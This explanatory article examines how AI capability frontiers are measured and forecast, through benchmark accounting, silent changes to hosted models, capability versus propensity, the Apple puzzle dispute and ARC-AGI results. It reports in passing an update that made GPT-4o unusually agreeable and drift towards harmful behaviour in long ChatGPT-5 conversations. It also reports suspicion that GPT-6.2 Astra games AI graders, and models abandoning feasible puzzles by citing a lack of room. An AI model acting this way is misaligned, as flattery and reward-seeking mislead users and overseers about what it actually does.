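# Judging and forecasting AI systems whose capabilities keep changing

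## What is a capability frontier, and what makes it move?

A capability frontier is the best performance any available artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches on a kind of task at a given date. Researchers use the idea to describe how far AI has come in areas such as repairing software or proving theorems, and governments and forecasters use it to judge what may come next. Developers release new systems so often that a result less than a year old may describe a system few people still use.

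A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns a text into a prediction of what follows. People rarely use a model alone. They use an AI system, which adds a scaffold and a budget. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. The budget limits how much computing the system may use on a task. Developers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

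A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One run of a benchmark gives a snapshot, which is a result for particular systems, tested in a particular way, at one date. A trajectory is a series of comparable snapshots over successive dates or releases. Most of the difficulty in building one is making the snapshots comparable.

The frontier describes how well AI systems perform, which is different from how widely they are used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate targets. A system can do a job well in tests even though few employers have adopted it.

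### What goes into a score

It is tempting to read a benchmark score as a fixed property of a model, like the weight of a car. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, rejects that reading. On Costa's account a score is an observation, which a model, a test and a procedure produce together at a particular time. With most of its subscripts removed, Costa's equation is

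Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

- Y is the reported score, for example 62%.
- θ (theta) is the ability of the model on the day of the test. Nobody observes it directly, and it may be several abilities instead of one.
- h is the test, which turns ability into a score. Each version of each benchmark has its own h, so a harder edition gives a lower Y for the same θ.
- p is the protocol: the prompts and the scaffold.
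- r is the computing budget.
- j is the judge, or scoring procedure. It may be a program that checks the answer, a person, or another language model.
- ε (epsilon) is error, including the luck of a particular run.

Costa calls this an accounting identity and does not try to estimate its parts from data. It works better as a checklist. Attributing the whole difference between two scores to θ assumes that the test, protocol, budget and judge all stayed the same, and that luck played little part. Scores are often published without the details a reader would need to check these assumptions.

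### Four ways a reported frontier can change

In an invented example, a benchmark consists of 100 small-business tax returns. In March, the best system anyone has tried on it runs a model called Alder 1 and completes 40 returns correctly, with no tools and one attempt at each.

In June the developer releases a new model, Alder 2. Testers run it with the same prompts, budget and scoring, and it completes 55. Here θ has risen, which is what most people assume has happened when a line on a chart goes up. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. It tested three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) with the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. Later releases solved a larger share of the tasks on all five benchmarks, which covered software,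 mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The same was true on a set of hacking exercises, tested with an overlapping group of models.

Now suppose Alder 2 never appears, but a tester gives Alder 1 a calculator, a searchable copy of the tax code and enough computing budget to check its work, and Alder 1 completes 55. The gain comes from better elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to draw out what a model can do. A chart of the best score in each month would show the same step from 40 to 55.

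The size of this effect depends heavily on the task. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million, and scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, also rose by about 12 points when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But scores on HealthBench, which tests responses to medical questions, rose by 0.3 points with a budget more than 600 times the usual one, and scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose about as little when the budget nearly doubled.

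The large gains should be read with caution because the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems and the gain varied widely from model to model. In half of the runs, the software also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right and let it try again, which a user who doesn't know the answer cannot do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it, which is still a large gain for an unchanged model. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models reach higher scores at large budgets, so a trajectory from tests with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate progress. Scaffolds can matter even more than budgets. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under two different scaffolds.

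In August the company that hosts Alder 1 cuts the amount of reasoning the model does by default, to save money, and tells nobody. The service still lists the model as Alder 1, but a customer who repeats the original test gets a score of 33. This can happen because most people use leading models through a hosted service and never hold the weights. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists things an operator may change while the service looks healthy from outside, including the weights, the hardware, the routing of requests and quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision.

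Outsiders have tried to measure how often such changes occur. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 hosted endpoints (the addresses through which programs reach a model). They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the first token of its reply, and found 37 likely changes to models whose names stayed the same. Their method can detect a single step of further training, so many of these changes may not have affected anyone's work.

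A date in the model's name does not guarantee that the system stays the same either. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names over two months, along with the identifier OpenAI attaches to each response to mark the configuration that produced it. Every dated version returned at least 37 different identifiers. OpenAI has not documented precisely what the identifier means, and a new one does not necessarily mean new behaviour. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders cannot confirm which system they tested than that the system's ability changed.

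For a case where the quality of the work really did suffer, there is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. Users had complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, was getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort.
- From March 26 a bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle.
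- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered one evaluation by 3%.

None of this affected the API, which outside programs use to call the models directly. So two people who tested "Opus 4.6" on the same afternoon in late March, one in Claude Code and one through the API, could have tested different systems. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

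Finally, the test itself can change. The maintainers of the tax benchmark correct errors in their answer key and rescore the returns that Alder 1 filed in March. Its score rises from 40 to 48, although no system has done anything new. Costa cites evidence that the same answers can also get different scores when a different language model grades them. Maintainers replace benchmarks once they are saturated, meaning that the best systems all score near the top. Sarma and colleagues say leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years. A long trajectory therefore usually has to span more than one test.

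Only some of these cases move the frontier. Correcting the answer key changes only the reported number. Giving Alder 1 a calculator and more time advances the frontier, even though the model is the same, because the resulting system completes more returns than any before it. Reducing a hosted model's reasoning can move the frontier backwards if nothing better is available, and a leaderboard of record scores will not show the decline.

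### Capability, reliability and propensity

A system is capable of a task if it can succeed at it, even if it doesn't succeed every time. A single score can hide how consistently it succeeds. For example, suppose two systems each score 60% on 100 tasks. The first solves the same 60 tasks at every attempt and never solves the other 40, while the second can solve any of the 100, but only six times in ten. Someone who can check the output and run the task again might well prefer the second system, but someone who needs the system to work unattended would want the first and would use it only for the tasks it can do.

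Reliability means this consistency, both across repeated tries and across small changes to the task. A system that completes a tax return and then fails when the client's name changes is capable but unreliable. McFadyen and colleagues measured consistency across repeated tries. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five independent attempts solved it, then calculated the share of attempts that succeeded on those tasks. Newer releases had a higher share on every benchmark except HealthBench.

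Propensity is what a system tends to do, as against what it can do; *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the contrast in almost those words. A strong tendency can cause failure in a system that has all the ability it needs. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For capability they use a standard model from the statistics of mental testing:

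P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it never falls as ability increases.

More of a tendency can hurt. For propensities θ stands for the strength of the tendency, and the task has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, between which success is likely:

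P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The factor A scales the curve so that its peak is 1, and a system can fail on either side of that peak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the certain option and $5 for the 1% chance. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

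The researchers pushed six model families towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and willingness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either alone. They deliberately made their own test questions easy so that lack of ability would not confound the results, so it is harder to say how much propensities matter on work near the limit of a system's ability.

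A model's propensities can also change while its name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and users saw the same model name throughout. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that Kirgis and colleagues ran on ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second run. Neither episode shows that the models' capabilities changed.

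### Why the frontier is uneven

Each kind of task has its own frontier, and these frontiers advance at different rates. Individual systems are often even more uneven. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released twelve days later, scores above 95% on both, so the gap reflects a limit of Inkling, not of the frontier.

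Leading models have had such gaps too. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding math problem, but scored 7.8% on the benchmark's games, partly because of the scaffold.

Part of the explanation is that different tasks draw on different abilities, so one value of θ cannot stand for all of them. Training probably widens the differences, because developers can give a model far more practice where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, than where success is a matter of judgement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, suspected on launch day, without early access to the system, that GPT-6 Astra would do best in verifiable domains and run into many problems with open-ended work (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*,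 2026). Spending can also move frontiers unevenly. If extra computing adds twelve points in advanced mathematics and almost nothing on medical questions, a general rise in spending will move the mathematics frontier much further.

The claim "AI cannot do X" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a model, a setup and a date. In March, "AI cannot do tax returns" might have seemed a fair summary of the invented benchmark, but it would have become outdated as soon as somebody gave Alder 1 a calculator. The statement "In March, Alder 1 completed 40 of 100 returns, with no tools and one attempt at each" would need correcting only if the answer key turned out to be wrong.

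## Why do observers draw opposite conclusions from the same failure?

Suppose that Alder 1, the model in the invented tax example, gets every return with foreign income wrong. One observer considers this a lasting limit, concluding that language models lack something the work requires and that later versions will fail in the same way. Another considers it a temporary gap and expects a later version to manage these returns. A third finds last year's exchange rates in the answer key, so the scoring program would have rejected a correct return. In that case the failure is a test artefact, meaning that the test's design or scoring rather than the system's ability caused it.

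### What one failure can show

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should shift somebody's belief between two hypotheses. Write L for a lasting limit, T for a temporary gap and F for the failure. Then

P(L | F) / P(T | F) = [P(L) / P(T)] × [P(F | L) / P(F | T)]

The left side is the odds, after the failure, of a lasting limit versus a temporary gap. These equal the odds before the failure multiplied by the ratio of the failure's probability under a lasting limit to its probability under a temporary gap.

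This example uses invented numbers and leaves artefacts aside. An observer starts at 50/50 between a lasting limit and a temporary gap. If the task is well beyond today's systems, failure is likely on either hypothesis, with a probability of 0.99 under a lasting limit and 0.90 under a temporary gap. The ratio is 1.1, so a failure moves the odds to about 52/48 in favour of a lasting limit.

The hypotheses differ much more about the next generation. Say that it fails with probability 0.95 under a lasting limit and 0.30 under a temporary gap. If it does fail, the lasting limit rises to about 78%. If it passes, the relevant probabilities are 0.05 and 0.70, and the lasting limit falls to about 7%. The same arithmetic works for people who start elsewhere:

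| Belief in a lasting limit at the start | After today's failure | If the next generation also fails | If the next generation passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 28% | 1% |
| 50% | 52% | 78% | 7% |
| 90% | 91% | 97% | 41% |

Two people who began at 10% and 90% are still 80 points apart after the first failure, and neither has made a mistake. The failure fits what each of them already believed.

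Observers start with very different views of what AI can do. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* contrasts Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought AI might do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, with François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, who held that language models cannot reason about novel problems at all.

A flaw in the test can make a failure even weaker evidence. If a puzzle has no solution, failure has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the odds don't change, however many models fail. This happened in a well-known dispute.

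### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers, at Apple, used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks between pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
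- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers change places along a row with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Researchers can make such puzzles harder without changing the rules, and a simulator can check every move. The Apple team took 25 samples per model at each size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per sample. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models both with and without extended reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without it did as well or better. On medium-sized ones, extended reasoning helped. Beyond some size, which differed by puzzle and model, both versions scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi,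 the models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

Two details suggested that the collapse was more than ordinary difficulty. As the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, though they had plenty of their token budget left. Performance also did not improve when the prompt contained the full algorithm and a model only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues cautiously interpreted the failure as a lasting limit, concluding that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

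### Impossible puzzles and abandoned ones

Part of the result was an artefact. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that Apple had scored models as failing these unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from the revised paper. They added that performance mostly collapsed from three pairs onward, where the puzzle takes only 11 moves, and the unsolvable cases cannot explain that.

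Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, ten times each. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but it struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle much simpler, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back without anyone leaving their agent. Still, the model had to write up to 200 legal moves in a row. The number of pairs, which Apple used to measure difficulty, was a poor predictor of how well the model did.

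Critics also blamed the models' output limit. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens a move, the full list of moves exceeds 64,000 tokens at about 13 disks. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) made a similar calculation in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* and said that it matched the failures Apple reported. It doesn't match them, because the models were collapsing at around eight disks, where the whole solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that in eight-disk puzzles the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255.

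In the revised comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes too early for the limit to explain it, and argues instead that the models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much room they have. A partial rerun of Apple's test, described in the Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, provides some direct evidence for this. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, stated the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working the moves out. This would explain why the working got shorter. It may also explain why, in Apple's data, the same model went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten.

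In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how common this was. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all of which fit within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then sorted the failures into those where the model abandoned the task, citing a lack of room, and those where it tried and went wrong. Abandoned tasks made up 73.4% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% for DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models Apple relied on most.

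A model might not have solved the tasks it abandoned. But Igbinedion and colleagues also found that a little further training on correct solutions without such complaints cut the behaviour by more than half. So much of the collapse in those two models came from a propensity that developers can change. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 10.7%, so almost 90% of its failures were attempts that went wrong.

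Those attempts still need explaining, and they occur even when the answers are shorter. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

### Accumulated errors

Small, independent errors could explain much of what remains. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes m moves without error with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.995, or five errors per thousand moves, the chance of a perfect solution is 86% at five disks, 53% at seven, 28% at eight, 8% at nine and under 1% at ten. The model's scores drop sharply even though its accuracy on each move stays the same, because every extra disk doubles the number of moves.

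Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models on nine puzzles, three of them from Apple's set. They predicted in advance that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grew, while pattern matching would collapse abruptly. They found abrupt collapses in a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and concluded that the models rely on brittle heuristics. But by the formula above, which the same paper gives for the Tower of Hanoi, even a sound reasoner with a small error rate collapses abruptly. Because both hypotheses predict abrupt collapse, stating the prediction in advance does little to strengthen the conclusion.

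*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) ran a sharper test, asking models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. It labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, as Apple had found, and the results fitted a curve for small random errors that accumulate. The paper takes this as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

Apple's team had already considered a version of this idea. They reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the random choice among likely next tokens. The collapse remained, and it came one disk earlier on the Tower of Hanoi. That makes unlucky sampling a poor explanation, but a model can also make small errors in computing which token is most likely, and temperature zero doesn't remove those.

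If the failure came from accumulated errors, it would be partly temporary. If developers cut the rate from five errors per thousand moves to one, the chance of a perfect ten-disk solution rises from under 1% to 36%. But at any fixed error rate, adding enough disks makes failure almost certain unless the system can find and repair its mistakes.

### Tools and newer models

Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. The models nearly always wrote a correct program, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes declared solvable river crossings impossible when it could use only text. With a programming tool, it simulated its first plan for getting 20 pairs across, found the flaw, and switched to a method that worked.

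Shojaee and colleagues replied that letting the models use tools would defeat the purpose of the exercise. A teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it limits the conclusion to models working alone. The capability frontier is what whole systems can do, and a system that writes and runs a program to solve the puzzle has solved it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, cares only whether the models are useful now, and finds that they are, whether or not they can reliably solve these puzzles.

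Newer models still collapse, but on harder problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini on its own solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size, and 91% inside a planning scaffold. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) covers stronger models on a different test, which gets harder as it requires deeper reasoning. At a depth of 255, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly perfect accuracy with tools and negligible accuracy without them.

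GPT-5.6 Sol also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, so its inability to carry out a very long procedure unaided has not prevented it from doing original mathematics. Apple's evidence supports a weakness in long, exact, unaided execution, which persisted in 2026. The larger claim that there is a barrier to reasoning in general looks much weaker.

### The best case for each side

Gary Marcus read the Apple paper as close to decisive. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he explains the failures rather than only listing them. Neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training data and badly to cases that don't, and Marcus has argued since 1998 that the whole family shares this weakness. On this account, a model may solve four disks and fail at eight because it has learned what solutions look like rather than the procedure for finding them. Marcus grants that many people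 also fail at eight disks, but he thinks a general intelligence ought to combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability.

The mechanism is also a reason to distrust a later success. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that public benchmarks soon end up in training data. Even a model that has not memorised the answers can learn patterns specific to the test and score higher without getting better at general reasoning.

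Apple's paper contains a possible example. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, whose questions had been public for longer. Human contestants did better on the 2025 edition. The Alignment Forum post, from the other side of the dispute, reports another example. Models do much better on River Crossing with three pairs when the characters have their familiar names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", than when they are actors and agents. The names would make no difference to a system that had worked the puzzle out from its rules.

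The case for expecting progress is that neural networks have already passed many supposed limits. The same post places Apple's paper in a 60-year history of claims that these networks had reached a fundamental limit. In 2020 GPT-3 struggled to multiply two-digit numbers, and by mid-2025 models could often finish software tasks that take a person an hour. A new claim of a lasting limit therefore needs strong support. According to the post, that support should include a strong empirical trend or an applicable theorem instead of a few toy puzzles, along with an explanation of why the limit matters for the work that language models already do well and why researchers trying to remove it would fail.

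These demands are reasonable, and Apple's paper does not meet them. But a record of past progress is evidence about limits in general, and it cannot show that a particular weakness will disappear, or when. Marcus's mechanism at least implies that failures should appear on problems unlike the training data. Developers do not publish that data, though, so after a failure it is easy to say that the problem must have been unlike it.

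### When no result would count

The prediction that "the next model will fix it" cannot be proved wrong if it names no model and no date. Somebody who repeats it after every release is in effect assuming that, even if the gap is temporary, each new model has perhaps a 0.90 probability of failing, compared with 0.30 in the worked example. Ten failed generations in a row would then raise the probability of a lasting limit only from 52% to about 65%.

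Sceptics can also explain away a pass, by replying that the developers trained on the puzzle or that it never measured reasoning. One reader who commented under Marcus's post that a model had solved nine disks also wondered whether OpenAI had tweaked it to do so. Such suspicions may be correct, but a sceptic who states them beforehand must also treat a failure as weaker evidence of a lasting limit. Suppose a sceptic says in advance that special training makes a pass as likely as not, even under a lasting limit. A pass then lowers the probability of a lasting limit only to 44%, instead of 7%. But a failure raises it only to 65%, instead of 78%, because the probabilities of passing and failing must add up to one. A sceptic who thinks of special training only after a pass is cheating, usually without realising it, by using the 78% after a failure and the 44% after a pass.

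Defenders of the models can change the criterion too. Lawsen's request for a program is a good test of whether a model knows the algorithm, but the models had failed a different test. The Alignment Forum post accuses Marcus of redefining general intelligence to include flawless execution. Marcus presents the definition as long-held. If it is, the two disagree about what matters, and more puzzle results will not settle that disagreement.

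A prediction prevents these moves if it specifies the system, the tools, the task, the pass mark and the date. For example, a sceptic might predict that by the end of 2027 no publicly available model, working without tools, will solve ten-disk towers in at least eight of ten attempts, with the disks labelled in random order. The full solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens, so nobody could blame a failure on the output limit, and the random labels would rule out a memorised list of moves.

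They would not rule out heavy practice on towers in general. To rule that out, both sides would need to predict how the same model will do on an unfamiliar puzzle of similar length. If Marcus is right about training data, the model should fail far more often on the unfamiliar puzzle than on the tower. If small errors are the only cause, it should score about the same on both. Utsho and colleagues report that gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others, which favours Marcus's explanation, although their puzzles also differ in how hard each step is.

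## What became of failures that were called fundamental?

Some failures that people took for lasting limits are now old enough to check. In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. They argued that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, had no real grasp of the world it wrote about. They gave it descriptions of ordinary situations that broke off mid-sentence and had it continue them. In one, a very thirsty person with a cold pours a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, and can't smell the drink. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained suit trousers wear a bathing suit to court.

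In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander revisited examples of this kind in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* and reported that newer models handled most of what older ones had got wrong. He credited the models' larger size. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using human ratings of its answers. The 2020 version only continued text, and a sudden death is an acceptable way to continue a short story about a suspicious drink. Douglas Summers-Stay, who ran the prompts for Marcus and Davis, compared the model to an improv actor who never breaks character. The newer models probably did better partly because their propensities had changed and partly because they had more common sense, but nobody measured how much each contributed.

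Marcus replied that passing particular examples proves little when the examples are public and new errors of the same kind are easy to find. New errors have since become harder to find, at least on a single try. In 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* from questions that are easy for people, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly.

### A bet on pictures

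Alexander's post also contained a bet that had nearly everything a testable prediction needs. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, drew attractive pictures but often gave properties to the wrong objects. A commenter called Vitor thought this happened because it lacked an internal model of the world. Alexander bet Vitor $100 that an image generator would overcome the problem by June 2025.

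They agreed on five prompts, one of which was for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat. The generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one picture that was right in every detail.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead, and Alexander judged them correct for three of the five prompts. Vitor and many readers disagreed, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In July 2025, Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o had met the terms.

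Size was only part of what changed in between. DALL-E 2 worked from a compressed summary of the prompt, which kept the general subject but lost much of the information about which details belonged to which objects. Imagen used a large language model to process the prompt. OpenAI trained its next generator, DALL-E 3, on much more detailed captions, and in GPT-4o the language model produced the picture itself. Vitor may therefore have been right that DALL-E 2's design could not do the job. The mistake was expecting the whole field to be stuck with the problem for three years.

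The terms also tested capability much more than reliability. If a generator gets any one picture right with probability q, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

If q = 0.2, this probability is 89%, and the chance of succeeding on at least three of five prompts is about 99%, so Alexander would almost certainly have won the bet even with a generator that got four pictures in five wrong.

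### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles so that memorised knowledge would help little. For five years they looked like strong evidence of a limit. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

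| Version | What it adds | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Rules to infer from a few examples | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder rules, often several at once | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | Under 1% (all frontier models, March 2026) | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the setup (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

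A preview of OpenAI's o3 beat the first version of ARC-AGI in December 2024, scoring 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing. o3 was a reasoning model, and OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allow. Chollet accepted the result as a real advance and said o3 was a different kind of system from the language models that had failed.

The o3 that OpenAI released the following spring, a slightly different model, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on one version was therefore a poor guide to the next. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires a player to explore, work out the goal, and plan a route to it, so a model could have been fully able to do the old task and still have failed the new one. The low score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show that the model had learned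 little more than the format of the earlier puzzles.

ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds, so the benchmark has two headline figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra as 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with an adapted one. With the standard scaffold, only the notes a model writes carry over from one turn to the next. The adapted scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns, and when the conversation grows too long, it replaces older material with a shorter version (compaction).

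ARC Prize published a fuller comparison for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard scaffold but never fell below 96.7% with the adapted one, even with no extra reasoning. This suggests that the model could work out the games, and that most of its losses in the standard scaffold came from having to reconstruct its earlier thinking.

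The 70.3% score is the one to compare with other companies' models and with the scores at launch, because every model gets the same plain interface. The 100% score is the better measure of the capability frontier. Comparing under 1% in March with 100% in November would overstate the model's improvement, because part of the gain came from the scaffold.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical of the high figure. It quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves. OpenAI says in a footnote that its changes to the settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The complaint is a good reason to publish both figures, as ARC Prize does. But the changed settings alone don't explain the high one, because the same changes had only tripled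 GPT-5.6 Sol's score, leaving it far behind Astra's.

ARC Prize, which made the test, had expected that an AI might solve the games but would need much more trial and error than people. With the adapted scaffold, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

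Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra support that caution. Mowshowitz finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and reports that most user feedback has been negative. Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests the ability to infer an unstated goal, among others, yet it shows a similar-looking failure at work. The cause may be different, though. Mowshowitz also thinks the model pursues whatever an AI grader would reward, which would be a propensity rather than an inability to understand the request.

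### Practice at a board game

A language model's weights do not change while people use it, so it can keep what it learns during a task only in its notes or the text it carries forward. Difficulty learning from experience is therefore a more plausible lasting limit than the failure in the grape juice example was. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 1, 2026) appeared to find such a limit.

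Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game obscure enough that they were unlikely to have learned it in training. The models played its opening segment 10 or 30 times and could take notes. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of their games would count. An expert had reached 20 of the 21 objectives. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far lower and were no better after 30 games than at the start.

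Epoch also looked at how the models were losing. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage, and a random player loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, often because they chased objectives without dealing with threats first. They also tried few of the possible decks, although a strong deck may allow twice the score of a weak one. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

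Epoch took this as evidence that AI systems remain fairly limited by what they have trained on. It also warned that a better setup might improve the results, and that developers could probably train for such games if they tried.

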